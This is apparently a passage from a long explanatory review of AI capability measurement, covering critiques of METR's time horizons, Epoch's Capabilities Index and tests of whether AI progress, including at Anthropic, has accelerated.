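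Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by scoring each method's predictions on task families left out of the fitting. Some of the scores assessed the horizon estimates directly. A 50% horizon loses points whenever the AI model fails a shorter task or solves a longer one. For an 80% horizon, the penalty for failing a shorter task is four times the penalty for solving a longer one. Both new methods had better average scores on all 12 measures than the same-slope logistic curve, which beat METR's standard method on 11 of them.

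Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, within the 2-to-30-minute range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. A rise in horizon from 4 to 15 minutes is almost two doublings on METR's chart, but the chance of success at any given task length changes little. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 to 30 minutes, although both are tenfold increases.

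The reanalysis partly supports METR's trend, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their model gives each AI system both a horizon and an ability score, and the ability score doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, the ability scores almost match METR's published horizons, more closely than the reanalysis's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

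They warn against assuming that the line stays straight beyond 30 hours. Horizons will increase quickly with little improvement in ability if difficulty rises slowly over some range of longer tasks, and will appear to stall if it rises steeply. This warning applies to the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026.

Tasks of the same length also differ greatly in difficulty. An independent Bayesian reanalysis, which combined the data with prior assumptions about plausible values, estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 22.

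Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. It could mean the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The second is shorter because the chance of success can't exceed 100%, so easy tasks can't make up for hard ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Bayesian reanalysis gives 21 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second. METR's published value was about 15 minutes.

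A METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the second definition because it fits the curve to all the tasks of each length rather than to an average task. A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model using the second definition, and it gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's estimates. He suspected that the outside analysis had mixed researchers' guesses with measured times and therefore overstated how much tasks of equal length differ. Two careful analyses that use the same definition can thus put the 80% horizon on opposite sides of METR's figure.

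### Few tasks in the decisive range

A model's horizon depends mostly on tasks it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. For the leading models of 2025, those were tasks of about one to four hours. A critic of METR's chart counted only 14 such tasks in the original set, so solving one more would raise the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points.

A handful of tasks can strongly affect a time-horizon estimate. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours. It had solved none of the tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. According to the critic, there were only six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. He suspected Anthropic had avoided training the model in cybersecurity for safety reasons, in which case the short horizon would partly reflect one missing skill.

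He also pointed out that METR had published the subjects of its tasks, so a developer could raise its model's time horizon, even accidentally, by training on similar problems. METR's private-only comparison can't rule this out, because the subjects of the private tasks are public too.

The critic's last objection was that the exponential trend might be an artefact of the method. He reproduced the trend using only each model's overall success rate and a fixed slope, without data on which tasks the model had solved. A METR researcher, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that many other curves produce the same exponential trend, including a deliberately crude straight line. The critic's result also undermines the trend less than it might seem to. If a test has similar numbers of tasks at each doubling of length, a model that solves a larger share of them will nearly always have a longer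 horizon, whatever curve the analyst fits.

The criticism that there are too few informative tasks is harder to answer, and METR accepts it. One of its researchers agreed that Opus 4.6's true horizon was too long for Time Horizon 1.1 to measure accurately, but disagreed that the wide intervals make the chart uninformative about which model is better. The choice of tasks moves all the models' horizons together, so the differences between models are generally significant even when their intervals overlap.

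Critics have urged METR to add more long tasks, but adding them is slow and expensive. METR spent several researcher-years collecting its incomplete set of human completion times. With Epoch AI, it built MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished, and its tasks were less representative than METR's existing ones. Longer work is also harder to turn into a self-contained test. METR is therefore exploring alternatives, such as using AI to estimate how long tasks would take people.

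### The trend and its possible continuations

The doubling time stays about the same under most of these changes. ErnestScribbler found that it moved by less than 10% in every variation of the human times. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the slope of METR's trend line unchanged. If all the horizons are 2.3 times too long, the true trend reaches any given level 1.2 doublings later, or about eight months at the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated. Even a tenfold error would delay it by less than two years.

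Errors that grow with task length change the slope, and they change it more over short periods. Suppose the latest model's true horizon is 36% below its published one, as SIMEX suggests for Opus 4.6, while the first model's published horizon is correct. The growth between the two models is then 0.65 doublings smaller than published. This lengthens a doubling time of 197 days measured over seven years to about 207 days, and one of 89 days measured over a single year to about 106 days.

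The estimated doubling time since 2024 is therefore less certain than the one since 2019. It had already fallen from 109 to 89 days when METR revised its tasks in January. METR (2026) notes that the new estimate lies within the old confidence interval, but that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. The old and new sets share many tasks, so the two estimates should have been closer than the interval suggests.

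Even the long-run rate could be biased. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger participants may have been given the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the easier ones, the newest models' horizons are underestimated, and true growth is faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data on which participants did which tasks, which would be needed to test this.

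It is less clear how the growth will continue. The Bayesian reanalysis fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data, which then ended with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The curves were an exponential, a quadratic and a power law that both allowed the doubling time to shrink, and a curve that levelled off at a maximum. All four predicted the results of individual runs equally well, with an average squared error of 0.067, and they differed little on a more detailed measure of predictive accuracy.

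A METR researcher objected that the analysis left out models from before 2023 and expected some of the curves to fit the longer record badly. When the analyst added the older data, the four curves still fitted about equally well, although none followed a bend in the trend that appears around 2024.

The curves differ far more in their forecasts than in how well they fit the data. The analyst calculated when the 80% horizon would reach 125 years of human work, a level that some forecasters associate with fully automated programming. With equal weight on the two accelerating curves, the average date was June 2030 if 80% refers to tasks of average difficulty and April 2031 if it refers to randomly chosen tasks. With the exponential curve, the date was about 1.7 years later. With the curve that levels off, the horizon almost never reached even one month.

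## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

METR's time horizon requires a human completion time for every task, and these times are slow and expensive to collect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, uses only benchmark scores, most of which already exist. It puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so an analyst can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The comparison relies on other models that were tested on benchmarks from both periods.

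### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho and colleagues predict the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* with the logistic curve that relates capability, *C*, to difficulty, *D*:

expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Each model has one capability value for all benchmarks, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope, α, for all models.

This method is close to item response theory, but it uses a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of its answer to each question. Results for individual questions are often unavailable, so this choice let Ho and colleagues include many more benchmarks. A drawback is that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the questions would be the same.

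The data are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs have no score. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions and took the rest from outside sources, which often used different harnesses. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark to another. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared prediction errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

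The scores alone can't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. A model with a capability of 0 should score 50% on WinoGrande, and a model one unit higher should score 73%. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

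### One model that links two benchmarks

In an invented example, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has an unknown difficulty. Both have a slope of 1. A model called Old has a score on only the easy benchmark, New has one on only the hard benchmark, and Link has scores on both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – | 0 |
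| Link | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | – | 73% | 4 |

Old's score of 50% puts it level with the easy benchmark, at 0. Link's 88% puts it 2 units above that benchmark, at 2, because σ(2) is 88%. Link scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 1 unit below, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. New scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so it is 1 unit above, at 4. The method can now predict the unmeasured scores, which are about 5% for Old on the hard benchmark and about 98% for New on the easy one.

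The distance between the two benchmarks depends entirely on Link. If Link's training data had included some of the answers, its inflated score would also change the estimate for New.

| | Correct scores | Link's easy score inflated to 95% | Link's hard score inflated to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link's capability | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Difficulty of the hard benchmark | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| New's capability | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.0 |

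Inflating Link's score on the easy benchmark makes New look more capable, and inflating Link's score on the hard benchmark makes New look less capable, although New's own result is the same in every column. Seven extra points on the easy benchmark shift New's estimated capability by almost a whole unit, because Link was already near the top, where the curve is flat. On the hard benchmark, it takes 23 extra points to shift the estimate that far.

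With ten linking models instead of one, a single inflated score would have roughly a tenth of the effect. Adding linking models doesn't help if most share the same error, for example because many developers trained on the same leaked answers.

Ho and colleagues looked for such an error by comparing two groups of recent benchmarks. For each benchmark in the first group, at least one leading developer had publicly reported a score, which the researchers took as a sign that developers optimise for that benchmark. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on this group than on the other, about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large (average *p* = 0.22). But with about ten benchmarks in each group, the test could easily miss a moderate amount of inflation.

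Anthropic runs its own version of the method on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, an independent reference page, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because too few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

### Tests of fit and robustness

The typical prediction misses the actual score by about 10 percentage points. Across all scores, the method explains 86% of the variation, but this overstates how well a single capability number works, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and knowing their difficulties alone would explain part of the variation. Within individual benchmarks, the method explains an average of 71% of the variation for those with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40.

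The results hardly depend on the S-shape. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explained 87% of the variation and did about as well as the S-curve in cross-validation. Anchoring the scale to a different benchmark also made little difference. When Ho and colleagues refitted the method to 100 random selections of the benchmarks, the median yearly improvement was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Including models with fewer scores produced similar capability estimates overall but more outliers.

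The researchers also checked the scale against METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of METR's models and used the rest for validation. Capability explained 85% of the variation. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%, so combining benchmarks usually predicts horizons better than relying on one. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. METR's tasks are mainly software work, so the check provides little evidence about other skills.

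Ho and colleagues are less confident in their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these benchmarks, and scores near zero give little information about how hard a benchmark is. They think the method probably overestimates the difficulty. If so, the estimates will tend to fall as better models score in the middle of the range.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive. The index used 41 benchmarks as of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and two of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

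Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It added older ones to cover a wider range of difficulty. Developers may publish only their most flattering results, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

The index fixes its scale with two models instead of a benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always scores 130 and GPT-5 always scores 150. These two values are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum.

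The paper's method estimated a single best value for each quantity, but the index now uses a Bayesian method that estimates a range of plausible values. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's published score is the average of its range, with a 90% interval around it. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The two anchor models have no intervals because the other models' positions are measured relative to them. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.1, which is close to an anchor, a score of 149.6 (interval 148.6 to 150.8), and LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, a score of 96.0 (interval 85.6 to 103.4).

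Benchmarks of the same difficulty can provide different information. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, compared with 13 on ARC-AGI.

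A model's score can change even if nobody retests it, because Epoch fits all the data together. For example, if several strong new models do badly on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty rises, and so do the estimated capabilities of older models that did well on it. The table compares an edition of the scores from about the end of 2025, published in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with one from about September 2026.

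| Model | Earlier edition | Later edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.93 | 149.97 | +0.04 |
| o3-pro | 148.75 | 147.51 | −1.24 |
| Grok 4 | 147.42 | 146.91 | −0.51 |
| o3 | 146.76 | 147.06 | +0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.42 | 146.93 | +0.51 |

Grok 4 ranked above o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the earlier edition but below both in the later one. All the changes are small compared with the models' intervals, so the reversal is weak evidence about which model is better.

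Changes in what counts as a model may also have contributed. Epoch AI once listed each reasoning setting separately, and an older table lists GPT-5 nano at high effort with a score of 138.8. The later edition has a single entry for GPT-5 nano, at 141.1. The upper anchor has also changed. According to a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, GPT-5 at medium effort was originally fixed at 150, but the edition from the end of 2025 lists GPT-5 at high effort with that score. Assigning 150 to a stronger setting lowers the scores of other models above the lower anchor.

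Comparisons are therefore safest within one edition. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. By about September, Fable 5's score had risen to 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro's to 161.7. The 0.8-point lead is smaller than the revision to either score, and the models' 90% intervals, 159.3 to 165.8 and 159.0 to 164.9, overlap almost completely.

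### A second factor among the models

Models rank differently on different benchmarks, but a single capability number for each model predicts the same ranking on all of them, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models generally did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

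Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a pattern in such differences. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models (the first component), then does the same for the remaining variation. The first component captured about half the variation, and its weights were all positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

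The second component had positive weights on tests in which models carry out computer tasks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on the video test VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest part of FrontierMath (−0.26). It was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

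The second component was only slightly larger than random data of the same size would produce, and Epoch describes it as borderline significant. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores from similar entries, which could strengthen or create patterns. The component could still plausibly reflect a real difference, because it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on programming and computer tasks.

Epoch calls the two possible explanations for the first component's dominance "deep" and "contingent". On the deep account, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. On the contingent account, the skills are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Under either account, benchmark scores would rise together. Epoch treats Claudiness as some evidence for the contingent account, since Anthropic's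 focus on programming did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. One proposed test is whether an unusual benchmark, unlike anything in the training data, follows the first component. Outsiders would find this difficult to test because they don't know what the training data contain.

Studies have also found different numbers of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell et al. (2023) found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić (2023) found only one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the difference to limitations in the tests and models studied. The number of factors may also change over time. In a separate analysis of four benchmarks, the first component explained up to 92% of the variation in 2023–2024, but only 64% after specialised reasoning models arrived.

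### People on the same scale

The single scale has more serious problems when it includes people. In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores and treated each group of people as another model. With 30 of the 38 benchmarks, the groups ranked in the expected order on Ho and colleagues' scale.

| Group | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
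| Domain experts | 2.54 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

GPT-5 had 2.81 in the same analysis, between individual experts and committees.

The Lab had removed the other eight benchmarks because they are easy for people but have been hard for AI. When it kept them, average people ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. Researchers had tested average people mainly on common-sense tasks, where they scored as high as 100%. Skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science tests, and they scored 22%, slightly below chance, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option questions. The method infers a task's difficulty mostly from how AI models fail, so it rated average people highly for succeeding at tasks they found easy.

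Sparse data made the problem worse, because most groups had only two to four scores and nobody had tested average people on the hardest benchmarks. Adding estimates for some of the missing scores moved most expert groups back above average people, who still ranked too high. The orderly result in the table therefore depends on leaving out the tests where people and AI differ most. It supports a comparison on technical and scientific tests but is much weaker evidence about human ability in general.

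An extension from the end of August 2026 replaced the single capability with four skills. Each benchmark has a weight for each skill, and a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The researchers named the skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
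| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long programming and computer tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on leading models |

The high scores on the second skill probably reflect breadth of recall more than research ability. On one set of chemistry questions, domain experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

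Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis at first produced different sets of skills. To get a stable set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as less qualified people on every skill, and that a new model tends to improve on its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the leading models still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

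The four-skill version predicted held-out scores far better than a single-scale version. The comparison included people, for whom one scale was already known to fail, so it doesn't show how much the extra skills improve predictions for AI models alone. Because of the assumptions, the exact positions of the human groups are less reliable than the finding that the ranking of people and models depends on the skill.

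### What a single index can still support

If the contingent account is right, the ECI resembles a consumer price index. It summarizes many things that could move separately, and its level depends on which ones the compilers include. It can still establish large differences. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 and the original GPT-4 scores 126.2, and their 90% intervals are almost 30 points apart. The choice of benchmarks is unlikely to explain a gap that large, since models have tended to improve on most benchmarks together.

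The index is much weaker evidence that a model is good at a particular task. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, which matters if that field is dangerous. Epoch therefore also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general index. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model that scores 160 overall.

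The spacing of the scale is a related weakness. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equality depends on the assumed shape of the curve, but a cut-off straight line fitted the benchmark data just as well. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but stretch part of the scale, making steady progress look like an acceleration or hiding a real one.

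## Testing whether progress has sped up

GPT-6 Astra set a record on the ECI in September 2026, but steady progress also produces records. To test whether progress has sped up, an analyst compares recent scores with the trend in earlier models' scores. Scores scatter around any trend, so an analyst who looks for an acceleration will often find a stretch that looks fast by chance.

### One line or two

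Suppose the best score on an invented index, recorded every quarter for two years, goes 99, 104, 107, 108, 112, 118, 121, 126, 133. A straight line fitted to the nine scores rises by 16 points a year, and the squares of the scores' distances from it add up to 23.6. Two lines that meet at the fifth score, the first rising by 12 points a year and the second by 20, reduce that total to 8.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because the second can continue the first, so the analyst needs to check whether the fit improved by more than chance would explain. The break reduced the total squared error by 15.6. The remaining 8 is divided by six degrees of freedom (nine scores minus the three numbers that describe the bent line), which gives 1.33. Dividing 15.6 by 1.33 gives an F-statistic of 11.7. If the true trend were straight, and the errors were independent and followed a bell curve,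 an F-statistic at least this large would occur 1.4% of the time.

That 1.4% is valid only if the analyst picked the fifth quarter before seeing the scores. Usually the analyst tries every possible quarter and keeps the break that fits best. Seven of the nine quarters could hold a break, so the probability that at least one would look this good by chance could be as high as 7 × 1.4%, or about 10%. The true figure is lower because neighbouring breaks use nearly the same data. Analysts can estimate it by generating thousands of series without a break, searching each one in the same way, and counting how often the best break improves the fit as much as it did in the real data.

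Even a real break can be hard to date. In the example, moving the break two quarters later raises the total only from 8 to 9.2. This six-month uncertainty matters when attributing the acceleration to a particular event.

### How soon an acceleration becomes visible

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly an acceleration would be detectable on their single scale for models and benchmarks. They simulated models whose capability suddenly began to grow two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. They generated benchmark scores from these trends, estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, and fitted a line with one break to the frontier models, letting the computer choose the date of the break. They counted the acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set ratio.

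With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when every model accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did, but the size of the acceleration made little difference.

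The method also often raised false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, if one in five records contains a real acceleration and the method never misses one, only about 40% of its alarms will be correct. The method's fixed ratio of slopes doesn't account for the fact that it searches for the break. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that then need other evidence.

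On the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units. This 1.95-fold increase was just below the researchers' threshold of 2. Epoch AI later found a 90% acceleration on the ECI in the same month, and notes that METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The ECI and METR's time horizons are based on mostly different tasks, so their agreement is stronger evidence of a change in 2024 than either break alone.

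### The effect of the starting point

It is less clear whether progress has sped up again since then. Epoch AI puts the frontier's growth since September 2024 at about 14 ECI points a year. The rate is higher when measured from a more recent record to Astra's score of 167, and it rises as the starting record gets later. The last two columns of the table show the rates if Astra's score were one or two points lower.

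| Starting record | ECI | Points a year to Astra at 167 | At 166 | At 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 15.8 | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 154.7 | 16.9 | 15.5 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 157.9 | 18.3 | 16.3 | 14.2 |

The published scores suggest that progress sped up during 2026. But all three rates are measured up to the same model, Astra, and if its score were two points lower, they would show a steady 14 points a year, the rate since 2024. A model's score can differ by about a point between editions of Epoch's table, and the uncertainty within one edition is larger. For example, Epoch once gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is as wide as half a year's progress.

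These errors matter more when the starting point is later. A one-point error in the gain changes the yearly rate by 0.9 points when measured from GPT-5, but by 2.0 points when measured from GPT-5.4 Pro, because only six months separate that model from Astra. Reporting only the 18.3 figure therefore means relying on the rate most sensitive to an error in a single score.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

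METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed test of whether progress has recently sped up, though it covers only one company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal records between 12 August and 29 October. The records covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, computing power, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. The blogger thezvi quotes much of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

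METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic refused a few of its requests for data. Partway through, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

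The main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's comparison of benchmark progress over the past year with progress from October 2023 to October 2025.

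The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on the report, that the interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. It also assumes a particular distribution of task difficulty. Other assumptions space the scale differently and give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

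Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They based this judgement, which applies to well-specified tasks, on internal evidence as well as the index. Some members disagreed. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration when it began, so prior expectations do not explain the conclusion.

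The comparison period could bias the result in either direction. It starts around the April 2024 break in Epoch's data, so METR may have compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that was already fast for the industry. But METR also lists reasons why Anthropic's own growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the 1.9 is a return to normal.

### A single jump or a lasting change

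A series can also jump once and then continue at its old rate. Suppose models improve by 12 points a year. After one year, a single jump of 6 points on top of that rate gives the same 18-point gain as a lasting increase to 18 points a year. After two years, the gains are 30 and 36 points. A line with one break can fit both histories at first, so telling them apart requires results from later models.

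This question arose in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's gain on the index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, from about 12 hours to 87. Todd, who also writes about AI forecasts, read Anthropic's data as about six months of progress in 2.2 months, but noted that outsiders thought Mythos was on trend on Epoch's index. A reader objected that both estimates relied on the same data points from Anthropic. If so, the disagreement came from the choice of trend, and the two estimates are not separate evidence.

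thezvi considers it valid to read the data from public models alone as a single jump in capability at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. METR could also use newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training "Model 2" in July, "Model 3" in August or September, and "Model 4" in September or October. According to Brinsa, METR could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it, and the newer models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

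These models also come at the end of the series, where each one has a large effect on the slope. Outsiders can't retest them, and the benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The evidence for a lasting change is therefore newer and harder to check than the evidence for the jump.

### Why the published rates differ

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure, 1.9, was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The three estimates thus come from the same data series, extended as newer models were added, so they are not independent confirmations of a speed-up.

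The evaluations in the index can also change. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it calculated the model's position from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used for earlier launches. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* found that all the values on the new chart had shifted slightly, so scores from different system cards shouldn't be mixed.

OpenAI's rate of 16.4 index points a year looks much less dramatic than the acceleration of 1.9 times. It is 17% higher than Epoch's 14 points a year for the frontier since September 2024, and close to the rate of 15.8 from GPT-5 to Astra. The 1.9 is the ratio of a new rate to an old one, so a company that started from a slower trend can show a large acceleration without progressing faster than its competitors. For example, a company that goes from 9 to 17 points a year has accelerated by 1.9 times, and one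 that goes from 14 to 16.4 by less than 1.2, although both now progress at about the same pace.

METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4 narrows the gap further. The remaining gap could come from the unreleased models, the mostly internal benchmarks in Anthropic's index, or a real difference between the companies. The public data can't separate these explanations, but they do show that 1.9 is a poor estimate of how much the whole industry has sped up.

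Anthropic's August risk report and METR use different baselines, so their conclusions can differ without contradicting each other. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR compared recent progress with a past trend, and AI had already been helping during part of that period.

The two positions were also closer than they looked. According to Brinsa, the private version of the risk report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Rounding matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning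 threshold.

### Cyber tasks and trends fitted in advance

An analyst can avoid the problem of searching for a break by fitting the trend first and then comparing new models with it as they come out. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tracks how well models carry out cyber tasks on their own. It has fitted two successive trends, and new models exceeded both.

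The value of such a result depends on how far above the trend the models are, since about half of all models should land above an accurate trend line. In the invented index, a line through the first five scores predicts 115 for the next quarter, with a 95% range of about 110 to 120. The actual score of 118 falls inside that range even though the rate has already risen from 12 to 20 points a year. The range widens for later quarters because an error in the slope has a larger effect further out. Only the ninth score, 133, is outside its range (116 to 132). A clear departure therefore takes a full year to appear in this example, even with little noise.

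Exceeding a second, newer trend is stronger evidence of a speed-up than exceeding the first alone, because the newer trend includes more of the recent progress. It is also harder to dismiss the first departure as a fluke of one model. But these results cover only cybersecurity, where developers may have made a special effort, so they don't establish that AI progress in general has sped up. Newer models could also exceed a trend based on older tests because they had better harnesses or larger computing budgets.

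### The cause of an acceleration

A break test shows when a rate changed but not why. The April 2024 break is usually credited to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the break comes several months before such models became common. The break date could easily be wrong by a few months, or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

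For Anthropic, METR is confident that computing power for training did not grow faster than before, which rules out one possible cause of the speed-up. Growth at a constant rate may explain much of the progress in both periods, but it can't explain why progress was faster in the second.

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and AI accounts for about 0.7 of that. Anthropic would therefore be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before if its use of AI had stayed at the old level. METR also thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, so the acceleration it measured began before AI was clearly the main cause. The timing of the break is therefore poor evidence for the 80% estimate.

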